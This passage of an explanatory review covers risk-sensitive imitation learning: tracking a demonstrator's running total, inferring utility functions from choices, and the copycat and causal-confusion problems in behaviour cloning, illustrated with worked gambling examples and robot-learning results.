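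The problem is easier if the reward is one of a small number, d, of known candidates. The imitator can then keep a separate total for each candidate and average the demonstrator's choices over occasions with the same combination of totals. The averaged policy matches the demonstrator's return distribution under every candidate. RS-KT needs hardly more demonstrations than before, since the number grows only with the logarithm of d. But the number of combinations, and therefore the memory needed, grows like (H/θ)^d. For RS-BC, the number of demonstrations also grows exponentially with d.

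Candidates can also be the components of a reward. We might know that a driver cares about minutes, tolls and discomfort, but not how much weight they give each. An imitator that tracks all three totals can match the driver's return distribution for any weights, but if each total has 100 possible values, there are a million combinations for every state and step.

The weights must stay the same throughout the episode. The paper lets them change from step to step, but its argument fails when they do, as Carl's game shows. Making the second flip worthless just sets the weight of one payment to zero, yet the imitator then no longer matches Carl.

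### Other memories and larger problems

If the running total is the wrong memory, RS-BC can use a different one. Lazzati and Metelli show that the averaging works for any grouping of histories where the current group and the latest state and action determine the next group. The imitator then reaches each combination of state and group as often as the demonstrator does. The memory could be the highest cost so far, or the total since a gambler last settled up, if the recordings include settling up as an action. For Carl, the memory could include the result of the last flip as well as the total. This would not change the distribution of his returns, but it would let the imitator reproduce his actual choices.

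Both methods are limited to problems with a small number of distinct states, because they need the same combinations to recur many times. A robot's camera never records exactly the same image twice, so a robot can't count what people did in each state. Lazzati and Metelli leave versions for large or continuous environments to future work, and they haven't tested their methods on recordings of people. They presented the work again at a workshop on AI in finance, as *Reformulating Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2026). That version starts from the risks people take in finance but has the same theoretical results and the same kind of simulations.

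Related work suggests that this approach could extend to larger problems. Pires and colleagues trained a neural network to reach chosen scores in Pong. The network receives the stock as an extra input, so it doesn't need a table of totals. It learns from rewards rather than demonstrations, but a network trained to imitate could receive the running total in the same way.

In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Wu, Zhao and Wu present a method that learns from fixed recordings in much larger problems. It estimates the distributions of both rewards and returns, and they tested it on simulated robots and on recordings of behaviour from neuroscience. It doesn't assume that the reward is known, which is the hardest assumption to remove from RS-BC and RS-KT.

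## Can a person's attitude to risk be inferred from demonstrations?

To predict what Ann would do in a new game, an imitator has to infer why she plays as she does. It can easily infer the wrong reason if it ignores her running total.

Suppose an observer knows the payments, sees only Ann's choices in s, and assumes that she is risk-neutral but makes mistakes. A common model of mistakes gives her a probability of playing risky of

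e^(5β) / (e^(5β) + e^(4β)),

where 5 and 4 are the average payments for risky and safe, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. Ann plays risky half the time, which fits only if β is zero. The observer therefore concludes that she pays no attention to the payments. An observer who didn't know the payments would conclude that she likes both options equally. Either observer would say the same about Bob.

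Allowing for caution doesn't help if the observer still ignores the total. An exponential player is indifferent in s at λ = 0.082, and a player who applies CVaR to the choice in s is indifferent at level 5/6. An observer who fitted either model would attribute the same mild caution to Ann and Bob and predict that the coin makes no difference to them.

### Two inequalities

An observer who records the total learns two things about Ann's utility function U:

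U(4) ≥ ½U(0) + ½U(10), because she plays safe when behind,

½U(10) + ½U(20) ≥ U(14), because she plays risky when ahead.

These inequalities rule out every linear utility function and every exponential one except the one with λ = 0.082. With that value, Ann would be indifferent both times, so it would be a coincidence that she always matched her choice to the coin.

Many other utility functions remain possible. Only relative differences in utility matter, so we can set U(0) = 0 and U(20) = 1. Ann's choices then imply that U(4) is at least half of U(10) and that U(14) is at most halfway between U(10) and 1, but they don't constrain U(10) itself. If we drew the three unknown values at random, in increasing order, they would fit Ann exactly a quarter of the time, Bob another quarter, and a player who ignores the coin the remaining half.

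The square root fits Ann, and so does ln(x + ½), a logarithmic utility for someone who starts with half a point. These two functions make different predictions:

| New situation | √x | ln(x + ½) |
|---|---|---|
| The coin pays 7 | risky | safe |
| Ann is behind, and risky now pays 10 with probability 0.7 | risky | safe |
| Total above which she gambles in the original s | 2.25 | 7.5 |

### Utility learning

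Lazzati and Metelli call this kind of inference utility learning. They assume that the demonstrator maximises expected utility, with a strictly increasing utility function. An observer could infer the utility from a known reward, infer the reward from a known utility, or infer both when neither is known. Lazzati and Metelli study the first case and leave the third, the hardest, for later work.

The feasible set contains every utility function that makes the demonstrated policy optimal. Lazzati and Metelli show that a utility belongs to this set if, at every combination of state, step and total that the demonstrator reaches, the demonstrator's action is at least as good under that utility as any other action followed by the best possible play. Ann reaches two such combinations in s, so we get two inequalities. Totals she never reaches add no further inequalities.

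They prove that two utilities in the feasible set can require different choices if either the environment's probabilities or its rewards change. The table above shows both cases for Ann.

Even in the original environment, an imitator can go wrong by planning with the wrong member of the feasible set. In one of their examples, a demonstrator takes a certain 0.5 when the alternatives are a 9% chance of 1 and a certain 0. Two utilities that fit this choice are:

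| Return | First utility | Second utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.099 |
| 1 | 1.111 | 1.1 |

Under the first utility, the 9% chance is exactly as good as the certain 0.5, so an imitator that inferred this utility might take the gamble. If the demonstrator has the second utility, the gamble is worth 0.099 to them instead of 1.099. The imitator would then lose 91% of the value, although the utility it inferred would show no loss. A clone wouldn't make this mistake, because it copies the demonstrator's choice without looking for equally good alternatives.

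The exponential utility with λ = 0.082 causes the same problem in our gamble. It is in Ann's feasible set, but it makes every policy optimal, so an imitator that planned with it could play like Bob.

### Asking the right questions

Demonstrations in other environments shrink the set of feasible utilities, because the utility must be consistent with all of them. Lazzati and Metelli prove that an observer who saw every optimal policy in every possible environment could identify the utility exactly, given at least three states, two actions and two steps.

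The proof uses an old method from economics, the standard gamble. Ann chooses between a certain 4 and a gamble that pays 20 with probability q and otherwise nothing. She is indifferent when q equals U(4), where U is her utility, scaled so that U(0) is 0 and U(20) is 1. If her utility is the square root, she is indifferent at a q of about 45%, and if it is ln(x + ½), at about 59%. A risk-neutral player would be indifferent at 20%. Finding the point of indifference for other certain amounts reveals the whole utility curve.

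In their model it takes a few more steps. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and the first reward depends only on the starting state and the action. Both results of a gamble therefore include the same first reward, so no gamble can have both 0 and the maximum return, H, as results. The proof gets round this by comparing:

- a certain 0.5 with a gamble between 0 and 1
- a certain 1 with a gamble between 0.5 and 1.5
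- a certain 1.5 with a gamble between 1 and H.

The three probabilities at which the demonstrator is indifferent give three equations for U(0.5), U(1) and U(1.5). Once the observer knows U(1), one standard gamble is enough to find the utility of any other return.

No real observer sees every environment, and a person who is indifferent usually shows only one of the choices they would accept. But if each new q splits the remaining range in half, ten answers are enough to locate the point of indifference to within a tenth of a percentage point, as long as the person never makes a mistake. Cheng and colleagues (2023) model demonstrators with CVaR instead of a utility function, and propose a way to choose new environments that narrow down the demonstrator's attitude.

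### Testing a utility function

Lazzati and Metelli propose two algorithms for learning from a limited number of demonstrations. The first, CATY-UL, tests whether a given utility function is compatible with them. It measures how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible policy under that utility:

gap(U) = (highest achievable average utility) − (demonstrator's average utility).

A utility in the feasible set has a gap of zero. CATY-UL works as follows:

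1. Sample every action in every state and at every step equally often, to estimate the environment's probabilities.
2. Round the possible returns to a grid and record the value of U at each grid point.
3. Estimate the demonstrator's return distribution from the recorded episodes, and average U over it.
4. Plan with the running total in the state to find the highest achievable average of U.
5. Subtract the result of step 3 from that of step 4, and add up these gaps over all the environments.
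6. Accept the utility if the sum is at most some threshold Δ.

With perfect data, the gaps in our gamble would be as follows, if we scale each utility so that U(0) = 0 and U(20) = 20:

| Utility | Gap for Ann | Gap for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| √x | 0 | 1.11 |
| x − 0.02x² | 0.33 | 0 |

The linear utility doesn't fit either player, and the two curved ones distinguish between them. But with a threshold of Δ = 0.5, CATY-UL would accept all three utilities for Ann.

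With enough data, CATY-UL correctly accepts every utility whose total gap is at most Δ − ε and rejects every one whose gap is above Δ + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Utilities in between can go either way. To test one utility in N environments with H steps each, the number of demonstrations needed per environment grows, apart from logarithmic factors, like

N²H²/ε².

As with RS-KT, the numbers of states and actions don't appear, though they do affect the number of samples needed in step 1.

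Testing many utilities on the same data takes more demonstrations, on the order of

N⁴H⁴L²/ε⁴,

where L is the steepest slope a utility may have. The estimate must now be accurate for any way of assigning values to the grid points, so the number of demonstrations grows with the number of points. The theorem also requires a very fine grid. With one environment, 5 steps, L = 10 and ε = 0.5, it would have 720,000 points.

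### Searching for a utility function

The second algorithm, TRACTOR-UL, looks for a utility that fits. It starts with a guess and repeats these steps:

1. Find the best policy for the current utility, using the running total.
2. Simulate that policy to estimate its return distribution.
3. Lower the utility of returns that this policy produces more often than the demonstrator, and raise the utility of returns that it produces less often. The size of each change is the difference in probability times a step size.
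4. Replace the result with the closest function that never decreases, is nowhere steeper than L, and has the right values at both ends.

Suppose we start with a linear utility for Ann and use a step size of 2. The best policy is to play risky every time:

| Return | 0 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, always risky | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Probability, Ann | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
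| Old utility | 0 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| New utility | 0 | 5 | 9.5 | 14 | 20 |

Ann gets a return of 4 more often than the risk-neutral player does, so the utility of 4 rises by 1. She gets a return of 10 less often, so the utility of 10 falls by 0.5. The utility of 0 is fixed. When she is behind, the safe choice is now worth 5 and the risky one 4.75. When she is ahead, the risky choice is worth 14.75 and the safe one 14. The new utility fits both of her choices after a single step, so the algorithm doesn't change it again.

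TRACTOR-UL returns the average of all the utilities it has tried. With high probability, the total gap of this average is at most ε after on the order of N⁴H⁴L²/ε⁴ steps. This guarantees only that the average explains the demonstrations well, not that it is close to the person's real utility.

In their trial on human data, Lazzati and Metelli ran the algorithm on the answers of one of 15 participants, chosen arbitrarily, with three starting utilities and step sizes from 0.01 to 10,000. A step size of 100 worked best from all three starting utilities. They say this is partly because many utilities fit one person's choices in one environment, so even big steps are likely to land on a good one. Small steps changed the utility so little that the best policy stayed the same. The starting utility also affected where the resulting curve lay. One curve was flat between 1,000 and 3,000 euros, as if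 the participant wouldn't care which of the two they won.

In simulations, the algorithm needed more steps as the number of environments grew, and the best step size fell to about 1. More states and actions made each step slower but didn't increase the number of steps.

### Do people's answers about gambles carry over?

Lazzati and Metelli also asked the participants eight standard-gamble questions, each comparing a certain amount between 10 and 2,000 euros with a chance of 5,000. The answers gave each participant a personal utility function, which the researchers then tested on the same person's choices in the five-step problem. They used CATY-UL to calculate what share of the best achievable utility each participant's choices gave up:

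| Utility | Average share given up |
|---|---|
| Square root | 13% |
| The participant's own, from single gambles | 22% |
| Linear | 28% |
| Square | 45% |

A single square-root function for everybody explained the choices better than the personal utilities did. It was better for 12 of the 15 participants and worse for two. The researchers suggest that people can't consistently apply their attitude towards single gambles to a longer problem, and that the square root may happen to suit this particular problem.

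The comparison also favours the square root because a flatter utility makes almost any policy look close to optimal, whatever the participants' attitude to risk. A policy that always returns half as much as the best one gives up 50% of a linear utility, 75% of a squared one and only 29% of a square-root one. Lower figures for the square root than for the linear utility are therefore weak evidence that the participants were cautious. The personal utility did do much better for one participant, who gave up 2% of it and 25% of the square-root utility.

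Two participants gave up no more than 1% under any of the four utilities. Their choices fit caution, risk neutrality and a liking for risk almost equally well, so no algorithm could have inferred their attitudes to risk from this problem alone.

### Methods that leave out the total

Earlier methods inferred attitudes to risk, but they assumed that past rewards don't matter. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, by Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017), introduced one of the first. It modelled people with coherent risk measures, a family that includes the mean, CVaR and the worst case. A person modelled this way acts as if the true probabilities were the worst ones in a certain set. The set contains only the actual probabilities if the person is risk-neutral, and all possible probabilities if they consider only the worst case.

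The method starts with the set of all possible probabilities, and each demonstration rules some out. It can also work for people who dislike not knowing the odds, since the set can represent their uncertainty.

One test was a driving game in which ten people used a joystick to follow another car as closely as possible without overtaking it. Every two seconds the lead car began one of five manoeuvres at random, slowing sharply 2.5% of the time. Some participants dropped back just before each manoeuvre and closed the gap afterwards, while others stayed close throughout.

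After one minute of data from each person, the method predicted the following distance better than a risk-neutral model for eight of the ten participants, with errors up to about 30% smaller. But the average errors across all ten were nearly the same, at 5.9 and 6.0. For one participant, the method had ruled out almost nothing, so it predicted extreme caution, and its error was twice that of the risk-neutral model.

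A coherent risk measure can't explain Ann's choices if she applies it only to future payoffs. If she plays safe when behind, her set must include a probability of 40% or less that risky pays 10. If she plays risky when ahead, the set can't include any probability below 40%. Both conditions hold only if the lowest probability is exactly 40%, and then she is indifferent. Majumdar and colleagues warn that if a driver switches from caution to risk neutrality halfway through, their method will still classify the driver as cautious. Ann switches whenever the coin toss puts her ahead. The game couldn't show whether drivers do the same, because the model treated each manoeuvre as a separate decision, regardless of the score so far. Singh and colleagues extended the method to several nested stages in 2018, but still modelled the environment more simply than a Markov decision process does.

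Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, took their model of people from prospect theory. Their demonstrator learns by trial and error and treats each result as a gain or a loss compared with what they expected in the current state. An option is worth the amount z at which the possible gains and losses balance. If losses count k times as much as gains, the value of risky in s satisfies

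10 − z = k · z.

With k = 2.25, the risky option's value, z, is 3.08, so the demonstrator prefers the certain 4. This holds whatever the coin paid, because the reference point depends on the state and not on past winnings. Setting k to 1.5 would make both options worth 4, which could explain why Ann plays risky half the time, but Bob would get the same k. The researchers also applied their method to a model of how ride-sharing passengers respond to price changes, using a real company's prices and travel times.

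*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers the whole return distribution, but its policies also depend only on the current state. It treats the reward as random and looks for reward distributions under which the demonstrator's returns dominate the imitator's, meaning that the demonstrator is no more likely than the imitator to get a return below any given amount. The researchers set the imitator's own attitude to risk themselves, usually as CVaR at level 0.05.

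Dominance is a strong requirement because it means everyone who prefers more to less would choose the demonstrator's returns. Attitudes to risk matter only when neither distribution dominates the other. Ann's returns, for example, don't dominate her clone's, because she finishes with 4 or less half the time and the clone does so only three eighths of the time. Under the real payments, the method's measure of this violation is 1.25 points. The method adjusts the rewards to reduce violations, so Ann's demonstrations would tend to move it away from the correct rewards.

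### Reward or utility?

Suppose a commuter avoids a drawbridge that is sometimes raised. They may dislike bridges, which would be part of their reward function, or they may dislike not knowing how long the trip will take, which would be part of their utility function. Their usual route is consistent with both explanations. But if they knew the bridge would stay down, we would expect them to use it only if the second explanation were correct.

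The main reason to infer the reward and the utility separately is that a reward inferred without the utility also has to account for the attitude to risk, and may then fail when the risks change. Lazzati and Metelli cite work by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2024) on how sensitive inferred rewards are to wrong assumptions about the demonstrator.

A single decision can't show whether a person has a curved utility for money or is risk-neutral and values each payment differently. Someone who chooses between 4 euros and a gamble on 10 may have a square-root utility for money, or may be risk-neutral and value 4 euros at 2 and 10 euros at 3.16. These explanations can predict different choices over several steps. The risk-neutral person adds up the values of the separate payments, so their choice in s never depends on the coin. The person with the square-root utility adds up the money before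 taking the square root, so their choice can depend on it. If a demonstrator's choices change with the running total, that is evidence about their utility, because a separate reward for each payment can't explain the change.

Choices without any risk depend only on the reward, so one can infer the reward from them before inferring the attitude to risk. Majumdar and colleagues did this in the driving game. Once the leader had chosen its manoeuvre, nothing was uncertain for the rest of the two seconds, so they inferred the driver's costs from that period. They then inferred the driver's attitude to risk from what the driver had done just before the manoeuvre.

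No reward that depends only on the state, action and step can fully explain Ann's behavior. Ann, Bob and their shared clone have the same occupancy measure, so they do equally well under any such reward. The reward can make Ann's policy optimal only if it makes safe and risky equally good in s, and then any other way of choosing between them there is optimal too. More generally, a demonstrator with a memory does no better under such a reward than their memoryless clone, so the reward can't explain why they used their memory.

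Adding the running total to the state removes this obstacle. The reward can then be zero at every step except the last, when it is the utility of the final total. If that utility is the square root of the total, a risk-neutral player with this reward plays as Ann does.

Applying an existing method for inferring rewards to the augmented state may not predict what Ann would do at a new total. If the method can assign any reward to any combination of state, total and action, it can explain all her choices by giving her 1 point for playing safe at a total of 0 and 1 point for playing risky at 10, but those rewards don't predict her choice at 7. A single function U of the final total is more useful because it connects her choices at different totals. Lazzati and Metelli also object that if the reward is unknown, the observer can't calculate the total, and would have to augment the state with the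 whole sequence of states and actions instead. The number of such sequences grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

Because the model is restricted to one function, it can also fail to fit a person's choices. Carl, who bases his choices on his winning streak, chooses differently at a total of 5 depending on which coin flip paid. The model can fit this only if he is indifferent between the options at that total, which he isn't.

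### Adding up a learned reward

An observer who doesn't know the reward could learn it first and then add up the learned values, but errors in the reward then become errors in the memory. Suppose Ann's utility is ln(x + ½), so she gambles when her total is above 7.5. An imitator that has learned this utility correctly, but has learned a payoff of 7 instead of 10 for the coin, will play safe when she would gamble. Small errors can also add up. If a learned reward is 0.1 too low at every step, the total is 4.8 too low after 48 steps. This wouldn't affect a risk-neutral imitator, because the same error at every step doesn't change which option is best.

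Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study an agent that never sees a reward. After each episode, someone says whether they prefer it to a fixed reference episode, and the agent estimates the reward from these answers. An adversary may reverse up to C of the answers. The agent tries to maximise conditional value at risk (CVaR) and uses the estimated rewards to track its distance to the threshold.

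Comparisons show only how much better or worse an episode is than the reference, so the agent doesn't know its absolute return. This is harmless for CVaR, because adding a constant to every return shifts the best threshold by the same amount. An imitator that applied a fixed square-root function to its total return would also need to know where zero is.

A reversed answer can change both the agent's estimate of an episode and its view of which episodes are among the worst. CVaR gives the worst episodes up to 1/α times their normal weight, so an error there counts for much more than in an average. Ni and Lai limit the damage by giving less weight to answers about kinds of episodes that the agent knows little about, since a single false answer has the most influence there. Over K episodes, the total CVaR lost compared with the best policy grows, apart from logarithmic factors and smaller terms,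 at most like

(d/κ) · √(K/α) + dC/(κα),

where d is the number of features in the reward and κ measures how strongly the answers depend on differences in reward.

The first term comes from ordinary noise and the second from reversed answers. Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.05 multiplies the first by about 3 and the second by 10. The second grows faster because an adversary can concentrate the false answers on the worst episodes, while ordinary noise is spread over many episodes and its effect is limited because CVaR's episode weights always average 1.

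If the agent also has to learn the environment's probabilities, CVaR magnifies errors in those estimates by a factor of 1/α as well. Suppose a return is 0 with a small probability p and 1 otherwise. As long as p is at most α, CVaR at level α is 1 − p/α. At α = 0.05, an error of one percentage point in p therefore changes CVaR by 0.2.

In simulations with 6,000 episodes, 20 reversed answers and α = 0.2, the weighted method lost about half as much CVaR as a version that allowed for false answers but weighted all answers equally. A method that treated every answer as true sometimes lost less than the weighted method. But when the adversary reversed 80 answers, that method's range of plausible rewards excluded the true reward at some point in every trial.

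The agent's risk level was a setting in these simulations. The comparisons couldn't have revealed anyone's attitude to risk, because people compared finished episodes, whose outcomes were no longer uncertain. To learn that attitude as well, the agent would have to ask people to choose between gambles, or watch them act before they knew the result.

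## Is it enough to show the imitator the whole history?

RS-BC works only if someone decides in advance what the imitator should remember. The alternative is to give the imitator the whole history of the episode and let it learn during training what matters. If that history includes every reward, the running total can be computed by adding up the rewards, so the imitator has at least as much information as before.

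Two kinds of neural network can use a history. A recurrent network reads the episode one step at a time and carries a list of numbers from each step to the next. It could use one of these numbers to keep a running total of the rewards. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, receives all the earlier steps together and can add up the rewards directly.

Showing the imitator the whole history is also useful because it covers memories that nobody thought to specify. A network could learn that Carl reacts to the last coin flip, or that a gambler starts a new count after cashing in the chips. In "Deal or No Deal", the earlier prizes and offers would show how far Frank's luck had fallen.

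### Recurrent clones of human operators

The best-known evidence that history helps comes from a study called robomimic. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, cloned people who operated simulated robot arms by remote control. For each task, one experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations, and for most tasks six operators of varying skill recorded another 300. The researchers then compared an ordinary clone with a recurrent one:

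| Task | Demonstrators | Ordinary clone | Recurrent clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a hammer between two arms | one person | 17% | 71% |
| The same | six people | 11% | 65% |
| Put a square nut on a rod | one person | 79% | 84% |
| The same | six people | 53% | 78% |
| Assemble a frame and hang a tool on it | one person | 29% | 19% |
| The same, from camera images | one person | 20% | 67% |
| Put a can in a bin | trained agents | 65% | 69% |

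Recurrence usually helped, especially on the long hammer task. The gain was only 4 or 5 points when the demonstrators were trained agents, but those demonstrations covered only the two easiest tasks, which may explain the small gain.

These gains may have nothing to do with attitudes to risk. The only reward was for completing the task, so the running total stayed at zero until the end. The history could instead have helped by showing, for example, how fast the arm was moving or which of the six operators was in control. It also shows what a person has already committed to. Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, give the example of someone steering around an obstacle, who picks the left or the right side and sticks with it. An imitator that forgets the choice may swerve between the two and hit the obstacle.

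Robomimic also shows that giving an imitator more information can make it worse. When Mandlekar and colleagues added velocities and joint positions to the exact object positions that some clones received, those clones' success rates fell by 49% to 88%.

### How an imitator learns to repeat itself

A common reason why extra information does harm is the copycat problem. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, explain it with a car that waits at a red light and drives off when the light turns green:

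1. The driver brakes at every step until the light changes and accelerates at every step afterwards. Each action except one is the same as the action before it.
2. The history reveals the previous action. This is true even if the imitator receives only camera images, because two successive images show whether the car moved. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) reports that imitators commonly learn to recover past actions in this way.
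3. During training, the imitator can therefore predict almost every action by repeating the last one.
4. When the imitator drives alone, the last action is its own. It is braking, so it goes on braking, and it never moves off.

Tests on unseen recordings don't expose the problem, because copying works there too. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) points out that errors are low in both training and validation, and that the imitator performs badly only when it acts.

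The copycat problem is one form of causal confusion, in which an imitator mistakes something that accompanies an action for its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, in which a clone sees a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, and learns to brake only when the light is on. The paper also reproduces results from a driving simulator, where a clone that received the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than one that didn't, but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

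People who care about risk are easy to copy in this way, because a running total often changes slowly. Suppose Ann plays the gamble 20 times in one evening and carries her winnings over. She plays safe until her total reaches 100, then gambles from then on. Her total never falls, so she switches only once, and half the time she has switched by the eleventh round. An imitator that repeats her last choice is right in 18 of the remaining 19 rounds (95%). Acting alone, it plays safe in the first round and keeps repeating that choice, so it never gambles. It averages 180 points, while Ann gambles in about nine rounds and averages 189.

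A rule based on her total would be right every time, so training still slightly favours it. But to find that rule, the network has to learn to add up as many as 39 payments, whereas copying requires it to look only at her last choice. An imitator that saw the total but not her earlier choices could not copy in this way.

### Remedies

Wen and colleagues tried to keep the imitator from copying the previous action. Their imitator first compresses the history into a summary and then chooses an action from the summary. A second network, the adversary, is trained to predict the previous action from this summary, and the imitator is trained to produce summaries that make this prediction fail. The adversary also receives the demonstrator's current action, so the training doesn't push the imitator to discard facts about the past that help to predict that action.

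They tested the method on six simulated robots with the velocities hidden, so that a single observation was not enough. These are the average rewards for four of them:

| Robot | One observation | Two observations | Two, with the remedy | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
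| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |

The second observation helped on five of the six robots even without the remedy, so copying reduced the benefit of history but didn't always eliminate it.

Another approach, proposed by De Haan and colleagues, is to train one network that can ignore any chosen subset of its inputs, and then find the right subset by letting the network act or by asking the demonstrator about a few situations. In DAgger, an older and more general method, the demonstrator says what they would do in the situations the imitator reaches. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, DAgger reached a reward of 701 on Walker2d after 100 questions and 2,170 after 1,000. Ann could fix her copycat this way by saying what she would do after it had played safe with a total of 120. But she would be describing a choice instead of making it, and people don't always do what they say they will.

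Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) call causal confusion "a standing hazard" in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, and say that none of the specialised remedies has been shown to work on a different form of the problem. They encountered it when they trained a small network to correct the actions of a large robot model. If the small network receives the large model's action as an input, it can cancel that action exactly, and then has to learn the whole task by itself. They prove that this follows from the training objective, so more data wouldn't help. They therefore left the input out. With two hours of human corrections, their method raised the success rate on a plug-insertion task from 10% to 53%.

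### Long histories since 2025

Many robots now use diffusion policies, a newer kind of imitator that starts with random actions and removes the noise in small steps. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, measured how well each action predicts the next. They found that these policies made too little use of their past actions, whereas older clones repeated themselves more than their demonstrators did.

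One remedy, past-token prediction, trains the policy to reconstruct its past actions as well as predict future ones. On four real tasks that require memory, such as transferring exactly two scoops, this policy had an average success rate of 70%, compared with 15% for a policy without history. A policy that received the history without the extra training almost never succeeded on three of the four tasks.

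The method did less well in tests by Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*. They gave the robot only the current image and images of a few key moments, such as the opening of a drawer. A separate vision-language model picked out these moments. On four real tasks, the average success rates were:

| What the robot received | Success |
|---|---|
| Current observation | 14.4% |
| Full history | 12.8% |
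| Full history, with past-token prediction | 31.8% |
| Current observation and key moments | 53.6% |

A robot arm trained with past-token prediction never succeeded at searching drawers for a key. Mark and colleagues suggest that this is because the arm pulls away from a drawer in the same way whether the drawer was empty or the grasp failed, so its past actions don't show which of these happened. Similarly, Ann's past choices show how often she gambled but not how often she won, so a network could reconstruct all her choices without knowing her total.

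Training the network to report the total might force it to keep track. Mark and colleagues trained a network to report a similar count in a simulated task where a robot types a seven-digit password and has to know how many buttons it has pressed. The network's reports became more accurate on unseen human demonstrations, but on the robot's own attempts their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. The robot makes mistakes that the demonstrators never made, so its histories become unlike any in its training data.

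This is a good argument for counting outside the network. In another simulated task, where a robot puts two lemons in a bowl, a version given the correct count did better than every version that had to work it out. Counting lemons from camera images is difficult, but if the rewards are already numbers, ordinary code can add them up without error.

Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, are more optimistic about full histories. They trained almost 200 policies, some on tasks where a robot moves an object to the centre and later returns it to the side it came from. When policies with long histories managed to move the object, they usually returned it to the correct side. Most of their failures came from handling the object badly, and more demonstrations or a better network design reduced these failures. On a version of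 Mark and colleagues' marshmallow task, where policies with full history had succeeded only 25% of the time, 100 demonstrations were enough for a high success rate. When data was scarce, training on a mixture of short and long histories raised the success rate by a factor of 1.25 to 2.

Mark and colleagues also found that, on one task, using the full history worked as well as using key moments once there were enough demonstrations. But researchers still disagree about basic details, such as whether to freeze the image-processing part of the network. Torne and colleagues trained that part on short histories, then froze it, and reported no loss in performance. Agarwal and colleagues found that freezing it often helped, while Mark and colleagues found that it substantially hurt performance. All three groups measured success at a task, so we can't tell from their results how well a long history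 would preserve someone's attitude to risk.

### How much data does a longer input need?

In the 20-round evening, an imitator that sees only the round number can face 20 different situations. If it also sees the running total, it can face at most 2,020. An imitator that sees the whole history can face about 1.5 quadrillion, because each completed round has six possible outcomes: the coin has two results, and the choice leads to a payment of 4, 0 or 10.

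A theorem by Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, relates these numbers to the data an imitator needs. Suppose the demonstrator never chooses at random, and the imitator picks the rule that best fits n demonstrations from a set Π that contains the demonstrator's own rule. Apart from constants, the imitator's average reward then falls short by at most

R · ln|Π| / n,

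where R is the largest possible total reward and |Π| is the number of rules in the set. We can treat the history as the state and pay the whole reward at the end, as the utility of the final total. The bound then covers average utility for any attitude to risk that a utility function can express.

If the imitator may choose either action in each situation independently, ln|Π| is 0.69 times the number of situations. For a shortfall of at most 0.1, on a utility scale from 0 to 1, the formula gives:

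| Input | Demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Round and running total | about 14,000 |
| Full history | about 10 quadrillion |

The formula would give about 140 demonstrations for an imitator that sees only the round number, but the theorem doesn't apply because no rule based on that number alone matches Ann's.

However, the amount of data needed depends on how many rules the imitator considers, and only indirectly on the size of the input. If the imitator considered only a billion rules based on the full history, and Ann's was one of them, about 200 demonstrations would be enough. Neural networks work with long histories because they don't treat every history as a separate case. But it is hard to know whether a network tends to learn rules like Ann's or rules like the copycat's.

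The theorem guarantees good behaviour when the imitator fits whole episodes well, so it doesn't contradict the copycat problem. Ann's copycat predicts 95% of her later choices correctly but gets almost every complete evening wrong, so it fits poorly by this measure. With enough data, the best-fitting rule would be Ann's own. A network can still learn the copycat's rule if it has too few demonstrations, or if training stops at a rule that fits well but isn't the best.

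Block and colleagues study imitators that see only the recent past but copy demonstrators who use their memory. They prove that the imitator can match how often the demonstrator is in each situation at each time step. To match whole episodes, it has to meet stronger conditions, and they prove that some such conditions are necessary. An imitator of Ann could again match her average return but miss her return distribution.

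Adding the running total to the state would not be enough to close the gap, even though a match at the last step would then include the final total. Their proof also relies on controllers that steer a robot back towards the demonstrated path after a small error, and no controller can do the same for a total. If the imitator wins 10 points too few early on, it stays 10 points behind unless it happens to win them back later.

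### What the record leaves out

Even a complete history contains only what someone recorded. If the record of the original gamble omits the coin's payment, no network, however powerful, can do better than the clone that is given only s.

In longer games, an unrecorded reward can also mislead the imitator about its own position. Suppose the record of Ann's evenings shows her choices but not her payments. Ann gambles only once her total has reached 100, and then she gambles in every later round. The imitator learns that one gamble is followed by more. When it acts alone, it starts gambling at a random moment and then continues, as if its own gamble were evidence that it was ahead. Researchers call this kind of mistake a causal delusion.

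*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) distinguishes hidden facts that the demonstrator can see from those that nobody sees. Ann's unrecorded payments belong to the first kind, as does any money she had before the game. If she arrives with 5, her square-root utility leads her to gamble even when the coin pays nothing. Recordings that mix days when she had money with days when she didn't would make her look inconsistent.

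Ann's earlier choices may reveal what kind of day it is, which is another argument for a long history. But an imitator about to act for her has no earlier choices of hers to go by, so it has to guess. If it then relies on its own choices, its behavior will be consistent but may not be what Ann's would have been that day. It would be simpler to tell the imitator how much money she has.

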